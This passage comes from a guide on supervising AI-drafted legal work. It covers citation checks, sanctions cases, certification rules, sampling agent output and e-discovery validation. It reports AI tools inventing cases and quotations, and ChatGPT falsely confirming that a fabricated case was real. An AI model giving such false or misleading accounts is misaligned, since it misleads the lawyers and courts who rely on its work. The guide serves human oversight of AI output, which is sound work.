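| The authority exists | Westlaw, Lexis or the court's own website | Invented case or statute | Real case under the wrong name |
| Court, date and parties match | First page of the decision | Invented name attached to a real reference | False quotation or description |
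| Each quotation is exact | Full text of the source, at the cited page | Invented or altered wording | Real words taken out of context |
| The case supports the point | The decision's facts, reasoning and outcome | Reversed or irrelevant ruling | Ruling that a later court overruled |
| It is still good law | A citator, which lists later decisions that mention the case | Overruled case, amended statute | Contrary authority that the brief never cites |
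| Facts and exhibits match the record | Exhibits, transcripts and the court's list of filings | Invented or misdescribed fact | Important fact that the brief leaves out |

Reviewers have to look up each citation outside the system that wrote the draft. In *Mata*, Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and ChatGPT replied that it was. A working link is also weak evidence that a case exists, because Westlaw and Lexis have both occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same reference number, according to UNC Law Library.

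Checking the citation's details would also have exposed *Varghese*, because the citation led to a different case. The fake text looked convincing and named a real judge as a member of the panel. Someone who searched by name might have found *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*, a real 2008 New York decision unrelated to the invented one.

To check a quotation, the checker can search the decision for a distinctive run of five or six words, then compare the whole passage, including anything the brief has cut. An exact quotation can still mislead if the words come from a dissent or from the judge's summary of the losing side's argument. To check whether the decision supports the brief's claim, the checker can write one sentence on who won and why before rereading the brief's description. The brief's wording is then less likely to influence how the checker reads the decision.

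The two main citators are KeyCite on Westlaw and Shepard's on Lexis. A warning in either may concern a different point from the one the brief cites the case for, so the checker has to read the later decision.

None of these checks reliably reveals what the draft has left out. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), an analysis of New York's court rules on AI, calls a fabricated citation an error of commission and a missing authority an error of omission. One New York judge complained of "jurisdictional slippage" in AI-assisted filings, which included ignoring appeals decisions that bound the court. Williams argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. This is too pessimistic, because a lawyer can run one fresh search on each main issue and read the cases the opponent relies on. That takes far less time than writing the brief and will expose some omissions, though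 it cannot prove there are none.

### Real cases with false descriptions

Many firms start by confirming that every cited case exists. A brief can pass this check and still have many problems, as the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows.

John Farris was appealing the longer sentence he received for playing a leading role in drug trafficking. Steven Howe, his court-appointed lawyer, had a staff member upload court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious when they saw the brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, including one attributed to the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines.

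All the sources were real. The brief claimed that the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. The brief also relied on *United States v. Anthony*, where the court had set aside an increase because of how the lower court counted the people involved. That question was irrelevant to Farris, and the defendant in *Anthony* had conceded that he directed others. Six hours of editing the draft did not expose either error, but reading the decisions would have exposed both.

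Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, gives a longer list from a brief in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The lawyer, whom the court fined, had filed 16 false quotations and five other serious misstatements. Sorting them by the check that would have caught them gives:

| Check | Errors caught |
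|---|---|
| The authority exists | 0 |
| Each quotation is exact | 16 |
| The case supports the point | 4 |
| Facts match the record | 1 |

The last error was the false claim that the opponent had never served a formal motion for sanctions. One of the false quotations was attributed to the opponent's brief, so the people most likely to notice it were certain to read it.

Some of the invented wording was close to real law. In *Fox v. Vice*, the Supreme Court did limit defendants to recovering the legal fees they incurred only because of a frivolous claim. A lawyer who knew the case could have relied on memory and accepted the false quotations from it. *Whiting* had cruder examples. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) describes a repeated quotation about frivolous claims attributed to *Adcock-Ladd v. Secretary of the Treasury*, a case about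 which city's rates should determine a lawyer's fees.

Elrod observes that AI errors are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, and that these are harder to recognise than fake cases. If so, a firm that checks only that the cited cases exist will catch a shrinking share of the errors.

### Late changes and merged drafts

A citation check doesn't cover changes made after it. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the supervising partner added the false citations after the first draft. A safer routine is to stop editing before the check, use software afterwards to mark every difference between the checked version and the final one, and repeat all the checks on any new or altered citation.

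The same applies when the sentence relying on a citation changes, even if the citation doesn't. If an editor deletes "in criminal cases" to save space, a decision that supported the narrower statement may not support the broader one.

Text from an earlier filing needs checking too. Howe's reply brief repeated two of the three false quotations in his main brief. A firm that lets agents reuse its old briefs should attach the checking record to each one, so the next lawyer knows which passages someone has checked against the sources.

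Combining several agents' drafts can create errors that were in none of them. American lawyers write "*Id.*" to refer to the authority cited immediately before, so moving a paragraph can leave a statement citing the wrong one. Two agents may use "Exhibit C" for different documents or cite the same case for opposite points. An agent may also rely on another agent's research note without opening the decision. If the note is wrong, the brief will repeat the mistake, and comparing the two won't reveal it. The State Bar of California warns that agentic systems can compound the risk from hallucinations. The final check should compare the merged brief with the original decisions and exhibits, not with the agents' notes.

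### A record of who checked what

The Sixth Circuit's questions to Howe are a useful guide to what a firm should record, and a firm with good records could answer them the same day. The court ordered him to supply a copy of every cited authority from Westlaw or Lexis and to explain any differences between the authorities and his briefs. It also asked who wrote the briefs, whether they used generative AI, and how they checked the citations.

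One line per citation is enough. It should give the source the checker opened, the passage that supports the point, the result of each check, the checker's name, the date and the version of the brief. For *Washington*, an entry might have read: "Opened on Westlaw. Quotation not found. Court upheld the increase; brief says reversed. Remove." The signer would have learned much less from a tick in a box. Williams points out that certifying a filing shows that a review took place, but not that it worked.

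The record should also show which checks a lawyer did. The Sixth Circuit held that Howe fell short by relying on "staff" to supervise the AI's work when he or another lawyer should have done it. A paralegal can collect the decisions, compare the quotations and run the citator, but a lawyer should read each decision and judge whether it supports the point.

### How long a 30-citation brief takes

The figures below are illustrative. They are for a brief that includes quotations with 20 of its citations and refers to the case record 15 times.

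| Task | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find each authority and match its details | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Compare quotations | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Read each authority for support | 30 | 6 | 180 |
| Check that it is still good law | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Compare facts with the record | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Compare the final version with the checked one | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | | | 360 |

The total is six hours, or 12 minutes per citation, which is twice the time the running example allows per item. Those six hours would use up the supervisor's whole review time for the day. If a paralegal did the tasks described above, the lawyer would still need 230 minutes.

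Half of the checking time is spent reading the authorities to see whether they support the claims they are cited for. A lawyer who only found the authorities and matched their details would finish in an hour, but would have missed every error listed in *Farris* and *Fletcher*.

Six minutes is an average. A well-known case cited for a familiar rule may take one minute, while a long decision central to the argument may take half an hour. Even with the supporting passage next to each citation, the lawyer has to read enough of the decision to see what the court decided and whether the passage is the court's own view.

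### Lighter checks for trusted tools

Bar associations have suggested that some AI output needs less checking. According to ABA Formal Opinion 512, the appropriate amount of verification "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task". For example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts may not need to read them all if the lawyer has tested the tool on some of them and found the summaries accurate. The ABA adds that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has had good experience with it.

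The Mississippi Bar's *Ethics Opinion No. 267* (2024) adopts this passage and advises lawyers to "trust but verify", treating the tool as a virtual assistant. Its main argument is that lawyers would have no reason to use a tool if they had to repeat all of its work by other means.

National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) rejects this advice. It argues that lawyers should treat output as unverified from the start, even if the tool worked well last week, because the vendor may have changed it since. The ABA itself calls these tools "a rapidly moving target" and cites the Stanford study that found high error rates in products made for lawyers. The article would accept a test on a small set of contracts only if the test were recent and used the same tool, settings and kind of document as the real task.

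Williams adds that experience on one task may not carry over to another. A lawyer who has used a tool successfully to summarise short documents may then ask it to draft arguments from long ones. According to Williams, lawyers also lack published evidence on how severe a tool's errors are and how easily a reviewer can spot them, so they have little basis for deciding where to check less. Personal experience is rarely extensive enough to replace that evidence. A tool that gets 2% of citations wrong would still produce 50 correct citations in a row about 36% of the time.

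Williams also uses *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the Mississippi case in which both sides filed fake citations, to argue that written policies fail because they do not specify how much checking a given tool and task need. This argument is less convincing because the judge found that the lawyer had ignored her firm's policy, and following it would probably have exposed the fake citations.

The disagreement is narrower for court filings than it appears. The ABA's passage about lighter checks concerns the general duty of competence. Elsewhere in Opinion 512, the ABA tells lawyers to review AI output, including citations, before submitting it to a court. The Mississippi Bar adopted the passage about lighter checks without that instruction, so the criticism applies more strongly to its opinion. A lawyer who read only the Mississippi opinion could reasonably think that using a familiar research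 tool justified a quicker check of a brief.

*Farris* weighs strongly against that view. CoCounsel comes from one of the best-known legal publishers, but the judges warned that lawyers must understand a tool's risks even when a trusted company provides it. They told lawyers to "carefully examine the accuracy of every citation" they present. Howe had not used CoCounsel for an appeal before, so the court did not have to decide whether years of good results would have helped him. But its instruction makes no exception for experience.

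The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, replaced him and referred him for possible discipline. Other courts may be more lenient. The law firm Kegler Brown compares *Farris* with *Dec v. Mullin*, which another federal appeals court decided four days earlier, and concludes that courts agree lawyers must verify AI-generated work but differ on how harshly to punish those who don't.

Lighter checks still make sense for work such as generating ideas or sorting contracts, where a lawyer will look again before anyone relies on the result. If a passage from that work later goes into a brief, it needs the full check.

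### Certification rules

After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit proposed a rule requiring everyone filing a document to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked the AI-generated text for accuracy. The court received 13 comments from judges, professors and practitioners, many of whom argued that existing rules already required accurate filings. It decided not to adopt the rule and put a reminder on its website instead.

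By February 2026, Elrod was writing that the problem was "getting worse—not better". This does not show that the proposed rule would have worked.

Florida took a different route. Several of its local courts had set their own requirements for disclosing AI use and certifying filings. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court replaced these with a single statewide rule in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*. It barred local courts from imposing their own requirements in a separate administrative order the same day. Since 15 June, anyone who signs a filing, with or without a lawyer, has represented that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". A judge can respond to a breach with penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

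| Court or state | What the signer would vouch for | Applies only to AI-assisted work? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit proposal, not adopted | No generative AI, or a person checked its text | Yes |
| New York model rule, which judges may choose to adopt | Careful review, with no fabricated or fictitious material | Yes |
| Florida rule, in force | Authorities exist and are accurately cited | No |
| California proposal | No authority is fabricated, misstated or taken out of context | No |

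A duty that applies to all filings is better than one that depends on AI use, because the signer may not know how a colleague found a case, as in *Johnson*. Florida's new wording also has no exception for honest belief, while the rule's older "good grounds" requirement extends only to the best of the signer's knowledge.

Florida's rule is less clear about real cases that are described falsely. "Accurately cited" could mean only that the name, reference and quotations are correct, or also that the case supports the point. On the narrow reading, the brief's claim that *Washington* reversed the increase might not breach the new requirement, although it could still breach the older one. California's proposed wording covers that error more clearly. Neither text expressly requires lawyers to check whether a case is still good law or whether the facts match the record, so neither is a complete checklist.

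### Does checking use up the time saved?

If every filing needs hours of checking, AI may save lawyers little time. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that greater efficiency from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible. Yuvaraj's reasoning is that AI models have no grasp of whether a statement is true and do not show how they reached it, while lawyers must stand by the accuracy of their work. Austin (2026), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, gives the idea as a formula:

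net value = efficiency gains − verification costs

In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis and applies it to research, drafting and document review. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply in a Canadian online legal magazine, objects that lawyers have always had to check their work and that Yuvaraj has no data on how long tasks take. The reply gives no timings for checking AI-generated citations either. A reader's comment adds that a lawyer can lose a lot of time looking for a case that does not exist. But at a 2% error rate, a 30-citation brief contains 0.6 false citations on average, so even at 20 minutes each, searching for them would add only 12 minutes.

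The objection about existing duties affects the calculation because only the extra checking counts against AI. Suppose a lawyer needs 20 hours to research and write the brief by hand. The final check then takes two hours because the lawyer has already read the cases. With an agent, the lawyer spends one hour on instructions, three on corrections and rewriting, and six on checking.

| | Brief by hand | Brief with an agent |
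|---|---|---|
| Research and writing, or instructions and corrections | 20 hours | 4 hours |
| Final check | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Total | 22 hours | 10 hours |

The efficiency gain is 16 hours and the extra checking takes four, so the net value is 12 hours. But if the lawyer has argued the same point before and can adapt an old brief in five hours, writing by hand takes seven hours in total, and using the agent takes three hours longer. On these figures, the agent saves time only when research and writing by hand would take more than eight hours.

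The paradox therefore holds for some briefs but not all. Checking time depends mostly on the number of citations and the difficulty of the cases, so a faster agent does not by itself increase it. But even if the agent needed no instructions and its draft needed no corrections, the lawyer would still spend six hours checking the citations in this brief.

Skipping the check would save those six hours, but *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still do it because sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to their reputation would cost more. Fines alone are probably too small to deter lawyers from skipping it. At $300 an hour, the check costs $1,800. The median monetary sanction in the American record is $3,000, so even if courts caught every brief with a false citation and imposed that amount, the average fine per unchecked brief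 would be 45% of $3,000, or $1,350. Most lawyers in the record paid nothing. The more serious consequences are removal from a case, discipline, lost clients and harm to the person the lawyer represents.

The saving also shrinks when a lawyer runs several agents. Two agents can draft two 30-citation briefs in a morning, but a lawyer with six hours a day for review can check only one. The other has to wait until the next day or go to another lawyer with time to read the cases.

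## Checking a sample when not everything can be read

A supervisor who spends six hours checking one brief has no time left that day for the agents' other work. The supervisor can cover more by reading a sample closely and using it to judge the rest. Sampling works well for finding faults that recur across many items but is likely to miss a single rare one, so it suits only part of a law firm's work.

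### Work that suits sampling

A supervisor who samples accepts that some errors will get out. In the running example, a random sample of 60 contains, on average, three of the day's 20 flawed items and leaves 17 among the 340 that nobody reads. A full review would miss only two but take 40 hours.

Sampling is therefore reasonable only if the firm could accept those 17 errors. Each should do little harm and be correctable later. Sorted documents and appointment reminders usually qualify, as do internal summaries that a lawyer will check before relying on them. Court filings, deadlines, settlement offers and advice that a client will act on still need individual review.

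For human staff, *Mazur* accepted sampling of routine work, and the SRA's guidance allows a small sample where the work is low-risk and standardised. If the work is high-risk or complex, the supervisor may need some awareness of every file. The guidance adds that a small sample should include work the supervisee has not asked the supervisor to look at. People ask about the items that worry them, so a supervisor who sees only those will never see the mistakes a supervisee was confident about. The same problem arises when an AI agent marks some of its output as uncertain, so the supervisor should also read items it did not mark.

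### Drawing the sample

The supervisor starts by defining the batch, for example all 400 items that the agents finished on Tuesday. All the items should come from the same instructions and the same version of the model. If the vendor changed the model at noon, the morning and afternoon items are separate batches, and a good result for one is weak evidence about the other. Nobody should send the items out until the check is over.

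A computer should then pick the items at random, so that each is equally likely to be chosen. People who choose by hand tend to take items that are short, involve familiar clients or are on top of the pile.

A purely random sample of 60 items from 40 agents will include nothing from about eight of them. If one agent has a wrong setting that spoils all ten of its items, there is a 19% chance that the sample contains none of them. Taking one item from each agent ensures that the sample includes a spoiled item, and uses only 40 of the 60 places. This works less well for a partial fault. If an agent spoils two of its ten items, the one taken from it has only a 20% chance of being bad.

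Dividing the batch by task helps for the same reason, and it lets the supervisor read a larger share of the riskier work. The results then need scaling. Suppose that the 400 items are 320 reminder letters and 80 file summaries, and that the supervisor reads 30 of each, finding one flawed letter and six flawed summaries:

- Letters: 320 × 1/30 = about 11 flawed
- Summaries: 80 × 6/30 = 16 flawed

The estimate for the day is 27. Combining the two groups would give 400 × 7/60, or about 47, which is too high because summaries make up a far larger share of the sample than of the day's work.

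### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the supervisor reads 60 of the 400 items, chosen at random, and finds nothing wrong. If 18 of the 400 were flawed, the chance that the first flawed item fell outside the sample would be 340/400. The chance that the second did too would be 339/399, and so on. Multiplying all 18 fractions gives about a 5% chance that the sample would miss every flawed item. A clean sample would be even less likely with 19 or more, so the supervisor can say with 95% confidence that the batch contains no more than 18 flawed items.

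A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. If all *n* items checked are clean, the error rate is probably below 3/*n*. Here that is 5%, or 20 items in the batch. The exact figure is slightly lower because the sample is a sizeable part of the batch.

The agents' usual error rate is 5%, so even a clean sample, after six hours of reading, barely shows that the day was better than normal. To bring the limit down to four flawed items, the supervisor would need a clean sample of 180, which would take 18 hours to read.

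| Flawed items among the 400 | Sample of 20 includes at least one | Sample of 60 includes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% |
| 4 | 19% | 48% |
| 20 | 65% | 96% |
| 100 | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

The top row shows why dangerous work should not be sampled. If one of the 400 items is disastrous, such as a letter that reveals one client's secrets to another, a sample of 60 has a 15% chance of including it. The supervisor would have to read 380 items to raise that chance to 95%.

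In the bottom row, a single fault has spoiled a quarter of the day's items. Reading twenty items takes two hours and is almost certain to reveal the fault.

### Allowing for the reviewer's own misses

These figures assume that the reviewer notices every flaw in the sample. If the reviewer misses 10% of flaws, as in the running example, the chance of catching the one disastrous item falls from 15% to 13.5%, and a reviewer who finds no flaws in a sample of 60 has to allow for up to 20 flawed items instead of 18. If a tired reviewer misses half of all flaws, that limit rises to 37.

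The same correction applies when the reviewer does find errors. If a reviewer who catches 90% of errors finds three flawed items in a sample of 60, the estimate for the full batch of 400 is 3 / 0.9 × 400/60, or about 22. Few supervisors know their own miss rate, but they can estimate it roughly by having a second person read some of the same items without seeing the first reviewer's verdicts.

### Deciding beforehand when to look further

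The supervisor should write down, before reading anything, how many flawed items will trigger a wider check. Otherwise it is tempting to explain away each error as it turns up. The number is a compromise between false alarms and missed warnings. For a sample of 60 and a reviewer who notices everything, the chances of triggering a wider check are:

| Trigger | Normal day, 20 flawed | Error rate doubles | Error rate triples |
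|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more flawed | 35% | 88% | 99% |
| 5 or more flawed | 17% | 75% | 97% |
| 6 or more flawed | 6% | 58% | 92% |

A trigger of four errors would cause a false alarm about every third day, and people would soon stop taking it seriously. A trigger of six would cause fewer false alarms but would often miss a doubling of the error rate. A single error that could seriously harm a client should also widen the check, even if the other 59 items are perfect.

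When the number of flawed items in the sample reaches the trigger, the supervisor should look for something they share, such as an agent, a template, a source document or a type of client. If they share something, the supervisor needs to check every item in the batch that shares it too. If they don't, the supervisor has to read the rest of the batch or send it back. Drawing another sample in the hope of a better result makes a bad batch more likely to pass. When the error rate has doubled, a batch passes the "6 or more" test 42% of the time on the first try, but 67% of the time if the supervisor allows a second.

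Under the arrangement described earlier, in which four of each agent's ten daily items are low-risk and need no individual review, six agents take up 324 of the supervisor's 360 minutes. The remaining 36 minutes are enough to review and repair about five low-risk items a day, or 25 of the 120 that the agents produce in a week. If all 25 are sound, up to 12 of the 120 could still be flawed. But if one agent develops a fault that spoils half of its 20 low-risk items, there is a 96% chance that a sample of four will include a bad one. A small weekly sample is therefore useful for detecting a faulty agent, but it is weak evidence of overall quality.

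### Errors with a shared cause

In the SRA's fictional account, the property firm used an outdated lease template for more than five years. Sampling the paralegals' work should have revealed the fault at once, but the supervising partner looked at their work only when one of them brought her a tricky question, and none of them thought to ask about the template. She did not investigate when the first clients complained, and the firm later had to compensate the affected clients.

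If the partner had picked one letter from each of the six paralegals every month, reading them at 6 minutes each would have taken 36 minutes a month. Every letter that relied on the old terms would have been wrong, so the first month's sample after the change would probably have included several of these letters.

However, she would have noticed only if she had compared the letters with the leases. Every letter would have looked perfect against the template, even if she had read them all. The calculations above treat a reviewer's misses as independent, so that someone who overlooks a fault in one letter will probably see it in the next. But a reviewer who uses the same faulty source as the workers will miss the fault every time. Reviewers therefore have to check the sample against something outside the agents' instructions, such as the lease, the client's own email or the current statute.

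The complaints were also evidence. One complaint about a standard letter is a good reason to check ten more of those letters, although the complaints could not show how common the error was because they were not a random sample.

### How courts accepted sampling in electronic discovery

Lawyers' experience of sampling a machine's work comes mostly from discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side hands over documents that the other has requested. A document that fits a request is called responsive. Large companies may have millions of emails to search, and for over a decade they have used software that learns from lawyers' decisions on some documents and predicts which of the rest are responsive.

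Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, appears to have been the first judge to approve this method. Five women had accused an advertising group and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, of sex discrimination, and the parties had about three million emails to search. MSL wanted to review and hand over only the 40,000 documents that the software ranked highest, at an estimated cost of $200,000. Peck refused to set a cutoff before anyone knew what it would exclude.

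Under the approved plan, senior lawyers would train the software, with seven rounds of corrections that each covered at least 500 documents. They would then read a random sample of 2,399 documents that the software had discarded. Peck did not say in advance how many relevant documents in that sample would be too many. A few that added nothing new might not matter, but one highly relevant ("hot") document might require retraining the software.

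Two measures are central to these cases. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the review found. Precision is the share of the documents it found that are relevant. If a company holds 10,000 relevant emails and its software selects 9,000, of which 7,500 are relevant, recall is 75% and precision is 83%. Checking what the software selected shows only its precision, so to estimate recall, someone also has to check the emails it rejected.

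Without such a check, lawyers are poor judges of how many of the relevant documents they have found. Peck cites a 1985 experiment in which experienced searchers looking for documents about a train accident believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but had found only 20% on average. He also rejects having people read everything as the "gold standard", citing research in which human reviewers agreed with each other only 70% to 75% of the time.

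Three years later, Peck (2015), in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, called it settled law that courts would let a party use such software on its own documents. He added that judges should not hold the software to a higher standard than keyword searches or human review. Rio Tinto's lawyers planned to finish by sampling the documents that the software had marked non-responsive. They would end the review if their corrections stayed within the margin of error, and otherwise train the software further and test again.

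### The *Broiler Chicken* protocol

Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, set out one of the most detailed tests, which applied whether people or software had done the review. If a party used software, a lawyer who knew the case had to read 3,000 documents: 500 that the review had found responsive, 500 that a person had rejected, and 2,000 that the software had excluded and nobody had read. The lawyer read them mixed together, without knowing which group each came from or how it had been coded.

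The recall estimate scales up each pile separately. With invented figures for a million documents:

| Pile | Documents | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review found responsive | 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 90,000 |
| Person rejected | 50,000 | 500 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Software excluded | 850,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 17,000 |

Recall is 90,000 / (90,000 + 1,000 + 17,000), or about 83%. Only 2% of the documents the software discarded were responsive, but it discarded so many that this amounts to 17,000 missed documents.

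Under the order, a recall of around 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review but does not prove one. The parties also had to consider whether the missed documents were new and important or repeated what they already had. If a substantial number of important ones remained, the review had to continue.

Two features of this protocol, the blind check and the sample of discards, would improve the supervision of agents. The blind check helps because a supervisor who knows that an agent marked an email "no action needed" is likely to read it with that answer in mind. To see how the sample of discards helps, suppose an agent reads 1,000 of a client's emails and builds a chronology from 80 of them. Checking the chronology against those 80 will catch events the agent misdescribed, but not events mentioned only in the other 920. Reading 50 of the 920 gives the supervisor some chance of noticing what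 the agent left out.

### Limits of the comparison

Discovery requires much less accuracy than most legal work. As Peck explained, a lawyer who signs a response to a document request does not certify that it is complete, and no lawyer could honestly do so with three million emails. A review that finds 80% of the relevant documents may be good enough, whereas a court can sanction a lawyer for filing a brief in which 20% of the citations are fake.

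Discovery also involves far bigger batches. The *Rio Tinto* protocol includes a formula for the sample needed to estimate a percentage to within two points, at 95% confidence. For a million documents it gives 2,395, or about a quarter of 1%. For the running example's 400 items, it gives 343. If the supervisor assumes beforehand that the error rate will be around 5%, the sample is still about 213. Sampling therefore saves a much smaller share of the work on 400 items than on a million documents, unless the supervisor accepts a rough estimate. To save more, the supervisor can combine several days' output into one batch, provided that the instructions and the model have not changed and the items can wait.

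Even a very large sample can miss relevant documents. If the software in *Da Silva Moore* had discarded 2.5 million emails, and a sample of 2,399 of them had contained nothing relevant, about 3,100 relevant emails could still have been discarded.

### Generative AI as the reviewer

The older software usually ranked documents for lawyers to read. Generative AI can follow written instructions to classify each document as responsive or not, which makes it more like an agent doing the work.

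Courts have asked for validation without setting a pass mark. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, lists two examples. A 2024 order in litigation against Uber required the parties to disclose recall but did not specify a percentage, and a 2025 order in a case about insulin prices describes a validation protocol. The article recommends defining what counts as complete before the review begins. Three of its five authors work for Relativity, which sells a generative AI reviewer called aiR.

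At a legal technology conference in March 2026, lawyers argued for and against aiR before a mock judge, who found the review defensible because of its recall and precision. Cameron (2026), in *Legalweek’s GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, called that reasoning "precisely the problem". The worry is reasonable because two reviews can both have 80% recall while one misses duplicates and the other misses the email that would decide the case. The *Broiler Chicken* order addressed this by requiring people to look at what the review had missed as well as the percentage.

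A real ruling followed that summer in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a federal case in California brought by subscribers who accuse LinkedIn of monopolising a market. LinkedIn used 25 keyword searches to narrow its files to 204,444 documents, and let aiR make the final decision on each. People then checked samples from each of the AI's categories. The subscribers wanted to see the results, including the elusion rate, which is the share of rejected documents that were responsive. If the AI had rejected 150,000 documents, an elusion rate of 2% would mean it had missed 3,000 responsive ones.

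The judge refused, applying the same rules as for earlier software, according to *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026). The number of documents alone was not enough, because the court wanted evidence of a specific gap in what LinkedIn had produced.

*Schulte* is weaker support for sampling than it first appears. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, point out that neither the subscribers nor the judge questioned whether AI could make the final decisions, so the court did not rule on it. The court also did not see how many errors LinkedIn's samples contained. Under the decision, the other side must show that documents are missing before it can see the figures that would reveal whether they are.

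Within days, another judge in the same district reached the opposite decision on disclosure. In a case against Uber, the Federal Trade Commission had objected to the scope of the documents the company was producing, and the judge ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of the training documents its reviewers had marked non-responsive. Berman and colleagues expect courts to keep ruling differently when the parties have no agreement.

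In *James v. Cerebro Systems*, the parties agreed on separate rules for generative AI, including separate validation calculations and a duty to disclose the prompts. Twigger, who presents a podcast on discovery rulings, had not seen such an agreement before and would not have signed it. It is safer for a supervisor to keep the sample, the threshold and the results, even if no court is likely to demand them, because they are the evidence that the checking worked.

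### Garfield.Law and its plan to sample

Garfield.Law, an English firm that the SRA authorised in spring 2025, is the clearest test of whether a law firm can move from full review to sampling. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, built it to help businesses recover debts of up to £10,000. The user uploads an unpaid invoice, and the system drafts the letters, the court claim and the documents for trial.

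The design of the firm's system removes some risks before anyone checks its output. The SRA said the system cannot propose case law and takes each step only after the client approves it. Named solicitors remain responsible for all of its output. Client approval is a useful check on the facts, since the client knows whether the invoice was for £900 or £9,000, but few clients would notice a legal mistake.

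Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reported at the time that Young was checking every document the system produced, and planned to move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in it. Sampling is attractive because checking a document can cost more than the client pays for it. Garfield charged £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter before legal action. If a solicitor's time costs £100 an hour, a six-minute check of the reminder costs £10. The Law Gazette said in May 2025 that checking everything personally would not be viable if the system became popular.

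The move does not seem to have happened by mid-2026. After the High Court's ruling in *Mazur*, Young said in Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* that a qualified solicitor still checked each document before it went out. He said he would recruit more solicitors if there were more documents than he could read, and that automated checks would be an extra layer. In April 2026, *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) again reported that a lawyer checked every document created with a language model. *A Spotter’s Guide to the AI Law Firm* (Wooff, 2026), published in July, still described Young as the person reviewing the AI's output.

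Garfield may not have needed to sample yet. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reported more than 600 claims in just over a year, roughly 11 a week. If each claim produced five documents and each document took six minutes to check, one solicitor would need a little over an hour a day. The firm therefore shows that a person can review everything at a modest volume, but it does not show whether sampling would be safe at a large volume.

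If the volume grows, the firm could still read every defended claim in full. Young told Legal Futures that these claims took the most time to check, and that official statistics put them at about 2% to 5% of cases. Of 600 claims, that is 12 to 30, and a purely random sample of one case in ten would include only one to three of them. Sampling is much better suited to reminders and standard letters. The system also records every step a user takes, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*, so the firm could add cases in which a client rejected or rewrote a draft to its sample.

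The reviewers would have to look for omissions as well as mistakes. In a television test, a supervising solicitor compared court documents written by Garfield and by her trainee without knowing which were whose. She preferred the trainee's because they contained more information, and said that a judge would have to ask "quite a few questions" about Garfield's. The test involved only one case and one assessor, but reviewers who counted only false statements might have passed Garfield's documents.

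LawFairy, a second technology-based firm, relies mainly on rules written into its software. The SRA authorised it in February 2026 for immigration work. A wrongly coded rule would affect every case it applied to, so a small sample should reveal it. Sönke Lund, a lawyer Thomas interviewed, worries that the system will not recognise when a client's facts fall under an exception. Such cases may be rare, and a random sample would usually miss them.

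Young now goes further than sampling. He told Thomas that his lawyers so rarely change a document that the human check "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". The firm could support this by reporting how many documents its lawyers have read and how many they corrected on a point of substance. If they had read 3,000 and corrected none, the shortcut of 3/*n* would put the error rate below 0.1%, provided they noticed every error. "Comparatively rare" is too vague for that calculation, and a low number of corrections could also mean that the lawyers had stopped reading closely.

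## Using AI systems to check AI work

Garfield's founder described automated checks as an addition to a solicitor's review. A supervisor with too much to read may want to replace that review with them, since software can check all 400 items in the running example without taking any of the supervisor's time. The value of an automated check depends on what it compares the work with and whether it misses the same errors as the other checks.

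There are three main kinds of check. A lookup searches a trusted database for each citation. An AI judge is a second model that reads the first model's work and gives a verdict. In a comparison, several agents do the same task separately, and a person or program looks for differences.

| Check | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Database lookup | A case exists and its name matches the reference | That a missing case is fake, or that a real one supports the argument |
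| AI judge without the decision's text | The claim looks plausible and the argument has no obvious gap | That the case exists or says what the brief claims |
| AI judge with the decision's text | A quotation is exact; the case probably does or does not support the point | That the brief has left nothing important out |
| Several agents on one task | At least one is wrong if their answers conflict; one may find a case the others missed | That an answer is right because they all gave it |

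### Looking up citations

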